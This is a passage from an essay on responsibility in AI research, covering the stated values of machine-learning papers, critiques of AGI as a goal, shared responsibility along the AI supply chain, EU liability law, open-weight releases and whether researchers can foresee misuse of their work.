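An environment that rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons has a very short program, so it counts for far more than one in which the agent has to comfort a grieving widower. This weighting may be reasonable for defining intelligence, which is all Legg and Hutter were trying to do, but it would be a strange way to decide what is worth doing.

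### Whether any research is undirected

Research always has some direction, because researchers have to decide what counts as a good result. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, tried to identify those decisions. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences, and noted every quality presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, added values as they found them, and finished with 59.

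Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The team also recorded how each paper justified its project:

| What the paper offered | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of a need in society | 68% |
| A need, but no explanation of how the work would meet it | 17% |
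| A need and a partial explanation | 11% |
| A need and a rigorous explanation | 4% |

One of the 100 papers discussed possible harm and another mentioned it. The other 98 did neither, including papers on swapping faces in pictures and identifying people in photographs.

These judgments are partly subjective, so pairs of annotators coded 40 per cent of the papers independently. They agreed substantially about social need and possible harm, but only moderately about which values a paper expressed. The sample is a bigger limitation, because highly cited papers may not be typical. The team chose them because they show what the field admires. The papers also predate a rule change described in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). NeurIPS began to require a statement of broader impact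 in 2020 and replaced it with a more flexible checklist a year later. So the figure of 98 per cent is probably out of date, at least for NeurIPS. A researcher who writes nothing about harm in a short paper may also still have thought about it.

Larger studies have since found a pattern broadly similar to the one Birhane's team found. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal ten values. Performance, generalizability and novelty stood out in AI-related fields such as computer vision.

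Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, examined about 102,000 papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. A language model extracted the main research question from each title and abstract, and a classifier decided whether the question concerned society, a category that included health care and misinformation as well as fairness and safety. The classifier put 12 per cent of the papers in this category. The figure was 8 per cent for teams of only computer scientists and engineers, and 35 per cent for teams that added social scientists or humanities scholars. Overall attention to society rose and fell without a clear trend, but computer scientists working without other disciplines produced a growing share of the papers that concerned society.

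The results measure slightly different things, since a paper can mention a social need without making it the main question. Together, they suggest that most AI research is undirected in the sense of having no stated social purpose, though it does have a goal, usually to get a better score than the previous paper.

Research can also serve an unstated purpose. Two members of Birhane's team, Pratyusha Kalluri and William Agnew, later helped study more than 19,000 computer-vision papers and 23,000 patents. According to Nature Asia (2025), they found that the field increasingly contributes to surveillance technology. In a random sample of 100 papers, 90 per cent extracted data about people. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 8 per cent of computer-vision papers focused on surveillance and that the most common tasks were general-purpose.

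Both findings can be true, because a method for tracking people through a crowd might help a police force or a designer of fire exits. The disagreement is over how much to infer from what a method could do. It would be unfair to say a student who improves such a method is working on surveillance, but she would be wrong to think her work has no direction because she hasn't chosen one.

### The case against aiming at AGI

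If researchers are always aiming at something, their choice of goal matters. A popular goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal.

They describe six traps, and several resemble the complaints about Asilomar. People who say "AGI" seem to share a goal when they mean different things. A vague goal also leads to bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. Researchers treat the goal as purely technical although it depends on judgments about which abilities matter, and Legg and Hutter's measure is one of the paper's examples. Money, fashion or luck can lead a field to adopt goals with little merit. Generality lets researchers put off deciding what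 a system is for, which the paper compares to a debt that grows more expensive to repay. Finally, a few wealthy companies choose the goal, while most of the people it will affect have no say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one grand goal, and involving more people in choosing them. They acknowledge that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps. Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, for example, proposed levels of AGI modeled on the levels of driving automation. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term now carries too much hype for careful definitions to help much.

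The argument about vagueness is persuasive, but it applies to broad slogans in general more than to AGI in particular. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field needs a single overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and very close to the Asilomar wording. They defend this goal by saying there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or scholars. That is true of a program that reads X-rays, but much less true of a general-purpose model with a billion users who want different things.

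### Why a majority may not settle what is beneficial

Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), called the general agreement that AI should benefit humanity "vacuous" unless someone works out the costs and benefits for different groups. Asking people may not settle what is beneficial, even if it revealed exactly what each group wants.

Suppose that a public funder can afford one large research program. It might pay for AI that diagnoses disease, AI that tutors children, or AI that protects small firms from cyberattacks. Three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

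| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | Diagnosis | Security | Tutoring |
| Parents | Tutoring | Diagnosis | Security |
| Shopkeepers | Security | Tutoring | Diagnosis |

Retired people and parents both prefer diagnosis to security, so diagnosis wins that vote by two to one. Security beats tutoring by the same margin, because retired people and shopkeepers prefer it. But tutoring also beats diagnosis by two to one, because parents and shopkeepers prefer it. Whichever program the funder picks, two-thirds of the public would prefer one particular alternative.

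The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It gives a good deal of power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the funder first votes between diagnosis and security, and then between the winner and tutoring, tutoring wins. If the first vote is between security and tutoring, diagnosis wins. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an official who wants a particular program only has to leave it out of that vote.

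Not every disagreement produces a cycle. If the options were a small, a medium and a large budget for the same program, and everybody preferred budgets closer to their own favorite, one budget would beat the other two. The funder could also split the money three ways, in line with Blili-Hamelin's preference for many goals, but any two groups could then vote to divide the third group's share between them. Or it could add up how much each program would help each person, but it would then need a way to compare a retired man's relief with a child's progress in algebra. Russell's definition of benefit in terms of people's preferences has the same difficulty whenever more than one person is involved.

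### Benefit without a political theory

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) that computer scientists' efforts to do "social good" lack a rigorous foundation in politics or in any account of social change. In his view, computer scientists say little about what "good" means and rely on vague notions of which parts of society are good or bad.

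He also criticizes how they try to bring about change, comparing it to a greedy algorithm, which always takes whatever step looks best at the moment. This works for some problems and fails badly for others, such as the deceptive maze. Suppose a team builds software that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial, and it makes fewer mistakes than the judges did. That is an improvement, but someone who thinks courts should jail very few people before trial may worry that better predictions will make the practice look scientific and make it harder to abolish. Measuring the software's accuracy won't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what courts should do.

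Green is right about cases like this, and they are common wherever AI affects the police, schools or welfare. His argument is less convincing as a general rule. A chemist using AI to look for a malaria drug doesn't need a theory of justice to know that fewer child deaths would be good, although she may need one to decide who should get the drug first. Political theories are also at least as controversial as the word "good", so requiring one would clarify the disagreement without ending it.

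Companies also use the language of benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite later reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in a contract to a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

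A company can want to benefit humanity and also need a clear term in an agreement with an investor, so the contract doesn't prove that the mission was insincere. But it shows that people replace a vague phrase with a number when the definition has consequences for them. Nobody seems to have agreed on a comparable test for benefiting humanity, so outsiders would find it very hard to show that the company had failed to do so. A mission statement does at least give employees and critics something to quote when the company acts plainly for its own benefit alone.

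### Clear harms and fair procedures

Defenders of the Asilomar principle have two good replies. One is that a vague aim can still exclude clear harms. People disagree about what it means to be healthy, but doctors still know that a patient with pneumonia isn't. Similarly, no sensible account of benefit counts an "undress" button that makes fake nudes of classmates as beneficial. The voting cycle does not affect this reply. If such a button were on the funder's list, all three groups would rank it last, so it would lose to every other program however the funder arranged the votes.

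This reply works best for forward-looking duties. A researcher can avoid obviously harmful projects and look for useful ones without a complete theory of the good. The reply is a weaker basis for blame, since it would be unfair to condemn someone for failing to meet a standard nobody has defined. It also leaves most real disputes open. For example, a coding assistant that saves companies money but makes it harder for graduates to find their first job is neither clearly harmful nor clearly beneficial.

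For those cases, defenders can say that a fair procedure can decide what counts as beneficial, without an agreed list of good things. People accept a jury's verdict without agreeing beforehand on who is guilty. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest something like this for AI. Everyone affected should be able to help deliberate about the common good and to dissent, and decision-makers should be accountable to them. The result would be legitimate even for people who would have chosen differently.

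A procedure can't eliminate the voting cycle, but it can deal with it fairly. For example, the funder could draw lots to decide which program sits out the first vote, so that no official could rig the result. Deciding who takes part is harder. A vote among a country's citizens leaves out foreigners who will use the technology and children who will grow up with it. A majority can also follow a fair procedure and still vote to spy on a minority, so the procedure needs limits that it cannot override, such as the rights and dignity in Principle 11.

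Each reply therefore depends on the other. Ruling out clear harms protects people from a bad vote, and the public can then choose among the remaining options by a fair vote. Together the replies give public funders and governments a workable version of the principle. They help a doctoral student less, because she can't consult the public before choosing a thesis topic. She can refuse to build the "undress" button, but when the harm is less obvious she has to rely on her own judgment and on what other people will do with her work later.

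## The view that responsibility is shared along the supply chain

A doctoral student who publishes a new method rarely meets the people it will affect. Other researchers improve the method, a company builds a product around it, and a customer uses the product. Many people who write about AI think everyone in this chain is partly responsible for any harm that results. This is a natural compromise between blaming only users and blaming only makers, but it leaves open how much responsibility each person has, and in a long chain everyone can blame someone else.

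### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it can be hard to say who is to blame for it. Blaming whoever was in charge can mean blaming a minister who knew nothing about the decision, while blaming the whole department lets the worst offender hide among the rest.

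Responsibility can also be hard to assign when several organisations contribute to an AI system. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which emergency patients can safely go home. The company that supplied the medical records had few from elderly people. The lab that trained the model checked its accuracy only for patients as a whole. The hospital had a long queue, so it set the system to send home anyone whose estimated risk was below 2 per cent. Each decision might be defensible, but together they lead the system to send home an old man who is having a heart attack. An investigator may struggle to find out who did what. Even with perfect records, she may find nobody careless enough to deserve much blame.

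According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, Thompson's remedy is to create extra oversight bodies and split conflicting responsibilities between different organizations. In the hospital, the manager who wants a shorter queue would no longer set the risk threshold. This would help, although it would also add another party to those who share responsibility.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that many hands were one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are:

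- bugs, which people in the industry shrug off as unavoidable;
- blaming the computer, as if the machine had made a moral choice;
- ownership without liability, where companies keep the rights to their software but use the terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

These three are closer to excuses than to real difficulties. A particular error may have been avoidable even though all large programs contain errors. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its software had errors, and its manufacturer had left out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models. Blaming a bug or the computer for the deaths overlooks the people who decided to trust the software alone.

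The problem of many hands is hard to dismiss because sometimes no single party is to blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how shared responsibility can weaken accountability until nobody can tell who should answer for a harm. It finds these gaps in accountability between organizations as well as within them.

### Engineers who pass responsibility along

In a 2023 paper, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus reported on interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about responsible AI guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many of the engineers did not think it was their job to consider such harms, or felt they lacked the power or skill to do anything about them.

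Widder and Nafus traced this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from separate components that others can reuse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their finding that engineers accept responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. For example, an engineer who writes a face-recognition component assumes that the customer will check how it is used, while the customer assumes that the engineer has already checked it.

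Modularity is usually good engineering. A programmer who needs to open an image file shouldn't have to know how the file format works. But a harm such as the old man's heart attack can come from combining components that each do what their makers promised.

Widder and Nafus don't think a longer checklist would solve this, because checklists assume that an engineer can see and control the whole system. They prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people start from their own position in the chain, admit how little of it they can see, and take responsibility for their relations with the people on either side of them. For the engineer with the face-recognition component, that might mean calling the customer to ask what the component is for.

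This advice is realistic, and it asks more of engineers than it may seem, since the customer might give an answer they don't like. Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common the attitude is, but an earlier study found something similar. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers who were committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility to their users. They thought of harm mostly as physical injury, and treated responsibility more as a matter of contracts, customers and regulations than of ethics. The exception was a developer of healthcare AI, who felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. So engineers may care more when they can picture who would get hurt.

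*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame someone else, because there are few standards for documenting who did what. The companies can suffer too, since a fault elsewhere in the supply chain may damage their reputation.

### Five grounds for dividing responsibility

Anyone who wants to divide responsibility needs a reason for giving one party more than another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes four grounds: contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. People often add profit. Applied to the case in which a boy uses a photo app to make a fake nude of a classmate, these grounds put the four parties in different orders:

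| Ground | Largest share | Second | Third | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to this picture | User | Firm | Lab | University team |
| Contribution to all fakes made with the method | University team | Lab | Firm | User |
| Knowledge | User | Firm | Lab | University team |
| Control when he made the picture | User | Firm | Lab | University team |
| Profit | Firm | Lab | User and university team (none) | |
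| Ability to prevent such fakes cheaply | Firm | Lab | University team | User |

Causal contribution seems the most objective basis for dividing responsibility, but the result depends on which harm one counts. The boy is the most direct cause of the picture he made. But if the harm is every fake nude made with the method, he contributed one, the firm contributed to all those made with its app, and the university team contributed to all of them.

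The boy is the most responsible, judged by both knowledge and control, and the firm that ignored complaints is second. Most people would also put the boy first. By the time he made the picture, the lab could act only through its contract with the firm.

Ranking the parties by their ability to prevent harm gives a very different order. The firm could have added a filter for very little money. The lab could have removed nudes from its training pictures, which would have protected people from every app that used the model but made it less useful to medical illustrators. The university team could only have withheld the method, which would also have kept it from everyone with a torn photograph to repair. The boy could easily have prevented the picture he made, but no others.

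Regulators sometimes act against a company in the middle of a chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the American communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden. Lingo did not generate the voice, but a telephone company can stop many calls at once.

Profit is the weakest ground for blame. Somebody who gives away an "undress" app as a joke is as guilty as somebody who charges for it. Profit is a better reason for making a company pay compensation, because a business that earns money from a risky activity can cover the losses from its revenue or buy insurance.

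There is no obvious way to combine these grounds into one number, and perhaps no need to, because they suit different purposes. Knowledge and control are close to the conditions philosophers set for moral responsibility, so they are the best guide to blame. The ability to prevent harm cheaply is the best guide for a legislator deciding who should have a duty.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the system, such as a bank that buys software to assess loans. But it says the bank may be unaware of a risk for three reasons. The supplier may keep what it knows confidential, the supplier may not know about the risk either, or the risk may appear only when several companies' components work together. The bank can deal with secrecy by demanding information from its suppliers, but this doesn't help in the other two cases if nobody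 knows about the risk.

### Civilian AI in war

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), Trusilo and Danks argue that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility when people use their systems in a conflict, even if they never meant to help an army, because they could reasonably have foreseen that use.

The principle is much like Forge's. In their example, someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

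The argument also depends on the factual premise that military use of civilian AI is foreseeable. Trusilo and Danks support this with recent cases. The defense company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on a language model from EleutherAI, an open-source research group. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for combat. Ukraine used Clearview's commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Trusilo and Danks also expect people to use civilian AI for propaganda and hostile acts short of war, and they warn that a civilian system could become a legitimate military target if armies come to depend on it.

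They describe the developer's responsibility as *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something cancels it. Developers can reduce it or even remove it by taking three precautions:

- **Testing what the system adds.** Panels of amateurs and of experts try the same task with the system's help. If college students can suddenly plan an attack about as well as experienced commanders, the developer should act before release.
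- **Watermarks.** The developer hides one signal in the model's parameters and another in its outputs, so that investigators can trace a harmful use back to the original model.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** The developer watches for use in conflicts and shares what it learns through a clearinghouse run by the government.

The factual premise is very convincing, but perhaps too easy to satisfy. Trusilo and Danks say that almost any civilian AI system could provide or amplify military capabilities. If so, the maker of a translation program has a *prima facie* responsibility whenever an army uses it to translate a document. But a developer has a strong reason to change the design only if they foresee a particular massacre, rather than just that armies will use the tool somehow.

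Military use can also be good. Identifying dead soldiers allows their families to bury them, and an invaded country may badly need help. A developer responsible for such a use might deserve praise. The argument therefore shows that developers should think about war, but it doesn't settle which wars and which uses they should try to prevent.

The precautions are sensible, but some are more useful than others. Testing before release is the most useful because the developer can still change or withhold the system. Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that a watermark in the parameters helps only if investigators can obtain the model. They dismiss worries about privacy by arguing that companies already make money from their users' data. This is a poor argument because an existing intrusion on privacy doesn't justify a new one.

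### Blame and compensation

The word "share" can mislead, because one person's blame doesn't reduce anyone else's in the way that one person's payment of compensation reduces what the others owe. If a woman pays a man to burn down a house, each of them can be fully to blame, and neither is less guilty if a third person supplied the petrol, knowing what it was for. Moral responsibility can therefore add up to far more than 100 per cent. In the hospital case it might add up to much less, because everyone was only slightly careless and the result was terrible.

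When several parties share the compensation for a harm, their shares must add up to the definite amount the victim lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that attention to who must pay can distract from other useful aspects of responsibility. Nissenbaum, for example, was more interested in accountability, or who has to answer for what happened. A company can pay for a harm without explaining it, and a researcher who isn't liable might still owe an explanation.

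Suppose that another user of the photo app makes and sells fake nudes of hundreds of women. A court sets the women's total damages at €10 million and assigns 50 per cent to the user, 30 per cent to the firm and 20 per cent to the lab. If everyone could pay, the user would owe €5 million, the firm €3 million and the lab €2 million, but the user has no money.

Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the women receive €5 million and bear the other €5 million themselves. Under joint liability, they can collect the whole amount from any party that is liable, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. The figures work out as follows, in millions of euros:

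| Rule | The women receive | User pays | Firm pays | Lab pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| User has no money, separate liability | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| User has no money, joint liability, women collect from the firm | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| User has no money, joint liability, women collect from the lab | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| User has no money, joint liability, court divides his share between the others | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

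In the third and fourth rows, whoever pays first can recover the other company's own share but gets nothing from the user. The lab could lose €7 million although the court gave it only a fifth of the responsibility. In the last row, the companies split the user's €5 million in the ratio of 30 to 20, so neither bears all of it.

When a wrongdoer can't pay, joint liability makes the other parties at fault cover the loss. This seems fairer than leaving it with a victim who did nothing wrong, and it gives a lab a reason to choose its customers carefully. The case for joint liability is much weaker when a party's share of the responsibility is tiny. A researcher with 1 per cent of the responsibility could face the entire bill if the others went bankrupt, and that prospect might stop her from publishing anything. Dividing the unpaid shares among the remaining parties in proportion to their responsibility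 helps a little, but not if she is the only one left with money.

### Duties under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties before anyone has been hurt, mainly between providers and deployers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains these terms as developers and users. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, the provider must manage risks, document the system and have it assessed before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions and arrange for people to oversee the system. Some deployers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

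These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

A company can also become a provider by changing what somebody else built. If a recruitment agency adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency takes over the provider's duties for the new system. The original provider must cooperate by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. This addresses the problem of suppliers who keep their knowledge to themselves.

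The original provider owes no such help, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for a small company whose product somebody has used against its wishes. But a large company could put this prohibition in every contract, knowing that customers will ignore it, which would bring back something like Nissenbaum's ownership without liability.

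From 2 December 2026, the July amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such pictures, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make such pictures.

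In the fake-photograph case, the firm would probably count as the app's provider under the Act because it sells the app under its own name, even though it used the lab's model. It had received complaints and added no filter, so it would now be breaking the law. The lab is harder to classify because the ban covers AI systems and the lab supplied a model. The boy isn't a deployer under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use, but the criminal law may still apply to him. The university team seems safe, since the amendment says the ban should not prevent the development of the underlying technical capabilities.

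This division fits fairly well with basing responsibility on what a party knows and how easily it can prevent misuse. It assigns the most responsibility to the party that can add a filter and correct reported misuse, and it doesn't make a deployer who edits holiday photographs answer for safeguards that the provider left out.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act is mostly about preventing harm. Compensation for victims comes from other laws, including the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Like older product liability law, the directive makes manufacturers liable even if they weren't careless. It explicitly counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A company that supplies a defective component is liable along with the company that built it into the product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts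 it on the market counts as its manufacturer.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, and five had made no known progress. Older products stay under the previous rules, so the directive will take time to have much effect.

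It deals with all four of Nissenbaum's barriers, at least on paper:

- When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
- A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so it can't simply blame a bug or the computer.
- No contract can limit a company's liability to an injured person.
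- If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

Under the directive, a third party's act also does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. If the directive covered the €10 million in damage from the fakes, the women could claim the full amount from the firm, whatever the user's share. The firm could then seek the lab's €2 million share under national law. But if the lab was a small company and the firm had agreed in their contract not to pursue it, the firm would pay the whole €10 million.

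The women probably could not use the directive, though. Each would have to show damage that the directive recognizes, such as medically certified psychological harm, because an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. They would also have to show that the app was defective. In deciding that, courts must take account of "reasonably foreseeable use", which can include some kinds of misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the behavior of children. But one passage explains foreseeable use in terms of lawful and readily predictable behavior, and selling fake nudes may be predictable but unlawful.

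The women's lawyers could reasonably reply that the AI Act's ban is a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Courts must presume that a product is defective when it breaks such a rule, so if judges accept this argument, a breach of the Act could lead to compensation. If they don't, the directive will mainly help people injured by malfunctioning AI systems, and victims of misuse will have to rely on other laws.

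### Open weights

All these arrangements work best when the maker keeps some control. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can watch for abuse, close accounts and install better filters. A lab that releases open weights, meaning the trained parameters, lets anyone run or alter the model and can't take it back. EleutherAI released its models this way, so it couldn't stop Palantir from using them.

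Such a lab has some responsibility for what happens after release, even though it no longer has control, because it gave up that control on purpose. Someone who lets a large dog off its leash in a playground can't defend himself by pointing out that he was no longer holding it. He is responsible because he let go, and the lab is responsible because it decided to publish. The lab therefore has to take precautions, such as testing for misuse, before release, while another company could take them gradually.

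Open release can still be right. It lets outside researchers study a model, and it lets a hospital run one without sending patients' records to another company. Most people who download a model don't want to hurt anyone. Those who alter it also make their own choices, and someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards takes on much of the responsibility for the result.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and the software is defective, the company can be liable in place of the volunteers who wrote it. The exemption protects the university team if it posts its code for free. It is less clear whether it protects a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services, since the directive can cover free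 products too.

The ban on fake intimate pictures can also apply to open releases, though what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. Much may depend on how courts interpret the phrase "significant technical modification". Further training can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, as Esvelt's experiment showed. If courts consider that kind of training significant, a provider will have done enough once its safeguards work in the version it released. If they consider it trivial, hardly any open image model could comply, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive such training.

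The law may also give companies a reason to give up control of their products. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still update a product may be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, while one that has lost all control is not. A lab that hosts its model therefore takes on duties that last for years, which it might have avoided by publishing the parameters and ending its involvement. Legislators could correct this by requiring more testing before an open release than before a hosted one, since a lab can quickly fix mistakes in a model it hosts.

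## Can researchers foresee how their work will be used?

A lab that tests an image model before release can look only for misuse that somebody has thought of. If nobody could have foreseen a particular misuse, the lab was neither reckless, because it knew of no risk, nor negligent, because there was nothing it should have noticed. Forge's view, Douglas's duty of care and Trusilo and Danks's argument about war therefore all depend on the factual claim that researchers can often tell roughly how people will use their work. Oppenheimer doubted this, and so did Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher.

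### Polanyi's double unpredictability

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared scientists with people who assemble a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Nobody knows the final picture, so the work goes fastest if each person decides what to try next. Polanyi concluded that any central authority directing scientists would bring science almost to a standstill. He called the aim of guiding science toward public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical" because science advances by unpredictable steps and its practical benefits are by-products of those steps, which makes them "doubly unpredictable".

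Polanyi's example came from a BBC radio panel in January 1945. Somebody asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one, although the theory was forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's formula E = mc². Polanyi granted that he and Russell might have done better. But he said Einstein could not possibly have taken the bomb into account, because a dozen or more major discoveries had to come first.

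He is right about Einstein, but the radio panel is weaker evidence, because two well-read men on the radio can't be expected to foresee as much as a specialist should. Specialists could foresee the use very well by 1945. In January of that year many physicists knew about the bomb but weren't allowed to talk about it. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

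Polanyi was arguing against central planning and said little about blame. He also deliberately set aside research in industrial and government laboratories. As an excuse for researchers, his argument works better for the choice of a topic than for the decision to publish. Suppose a student starting a project has a 1 in 5 chance of guessing what she will find and, once she knows the finding, a 1 in 4 chance of guessing its main use. At the start, her chance of guessing both is 1 in 20. When she decides whether to post her code, she already knows the finding, so her chance of guessing its main use is 1 in 4.

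### Forge's reply

According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, Forge thinks Polanyi was wrong that findings are unpredictable. Scientists rely on the known properties of atoms, compounds and viruses, and they expect their results to fit the theories they already accept. In his own chapter on outcomes, Forge agrees that people usually find uses for highly theoretical work by accident. Einstein regarded his formula as a peculiarity and didn't expect anyone to confirm it. But most scientists solve puzzles within an established theory, so Polanyi's example was unusual.

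Forge's evidence that scientists can also predict applications comes from patents, since an applicant has to foresee what the invention could be good for. This refutes the claim that nobody can foresee any use, but applicants describe uses they hope to sell. If the university team in the photo-editing case had patented its method, it would have described repairing scratches and torn corners, and would have had no reason to mention fake nudes. To predict misuse, a researcher has to imagine what a stranger with different aims would do with her work, which a patent application doesn't require.

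Forge concedes that the uses of what he calls genuine innovation, in which several lines of science and technology come together, seem unpredictable.

Researchers can foresee the uses of routine puzzle-solving more easily than those of innovative work. A slightly more accurate face recognition method will help with whatever people already use face recognition for, and its author can find out what that is. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is closer to innovation. The researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. They planned to try it on images and sound, so they foresaw that it would have broad uses, but it would be absurd to blame them for not foreseeing that people would use it to write fake product reviews.

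### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission that looked for harms from the motor car early in the twentieth century. It thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, and it missed nearly everything that cars would do to cities.

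Collingridge wanted decision-makers to rely less on prediction by preferring technologies they could correct later and watching for signs of trouble. A lab that hosts its own image model can work this way, but one that publishes the parameters can't, and on the day of release it still knows very little about how people will use the model. The difficulty of foresight is therefore a better reason for releasing a model in stages than for releasing it all at once.

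### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

Polanyi's claim is easier to test on a whole field than on one scientist. In the 2025 *Nature* study of computer vision, Kalluri, Agnew and their colleagues linked papers from a long-running conference to patents that drew on them. This work focused mainly on detecting people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In the random sample that the team read by hand, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, Nature Asia reports. Some involved analyzing faces and other body parts, some involved following people through everyday activities such as shopping, and some involved analyzing the places where people live and work.

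The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Part of that rise presumably reflects the growth of the field, and a patented invention may never be used. The team also defined surveillance broadly. CSET's estimate, which covered papers from 2015 to 2019, was much lower. CSET counted work on algorithms that could track individuals or groups, such as face recognition, and noted that companies often use them for harmless purposes such as tagging friends in photos.

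Even with those reservations, the study counts against the claim that uses are a matter of chance. A student who improved a method for tracking pedestrians in 2015 could have known that companies had been patenting products based on such methods for twenty years, even though she could not have known which company would patent one based on hers. A student who does the same work now can read the count in the *Nature* study, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it was.

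The field's vocabulary may have made the pattern harder to see. Researchers call finding things in a picture "object detection", and many papers count people among the objects. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. That is plausible, though the study can't show what any particular researcher was thinking. Learning this vocabulary from teachers also partly excuses a student, but it excuses the teachers much less.

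### What researchers write when a conference asks

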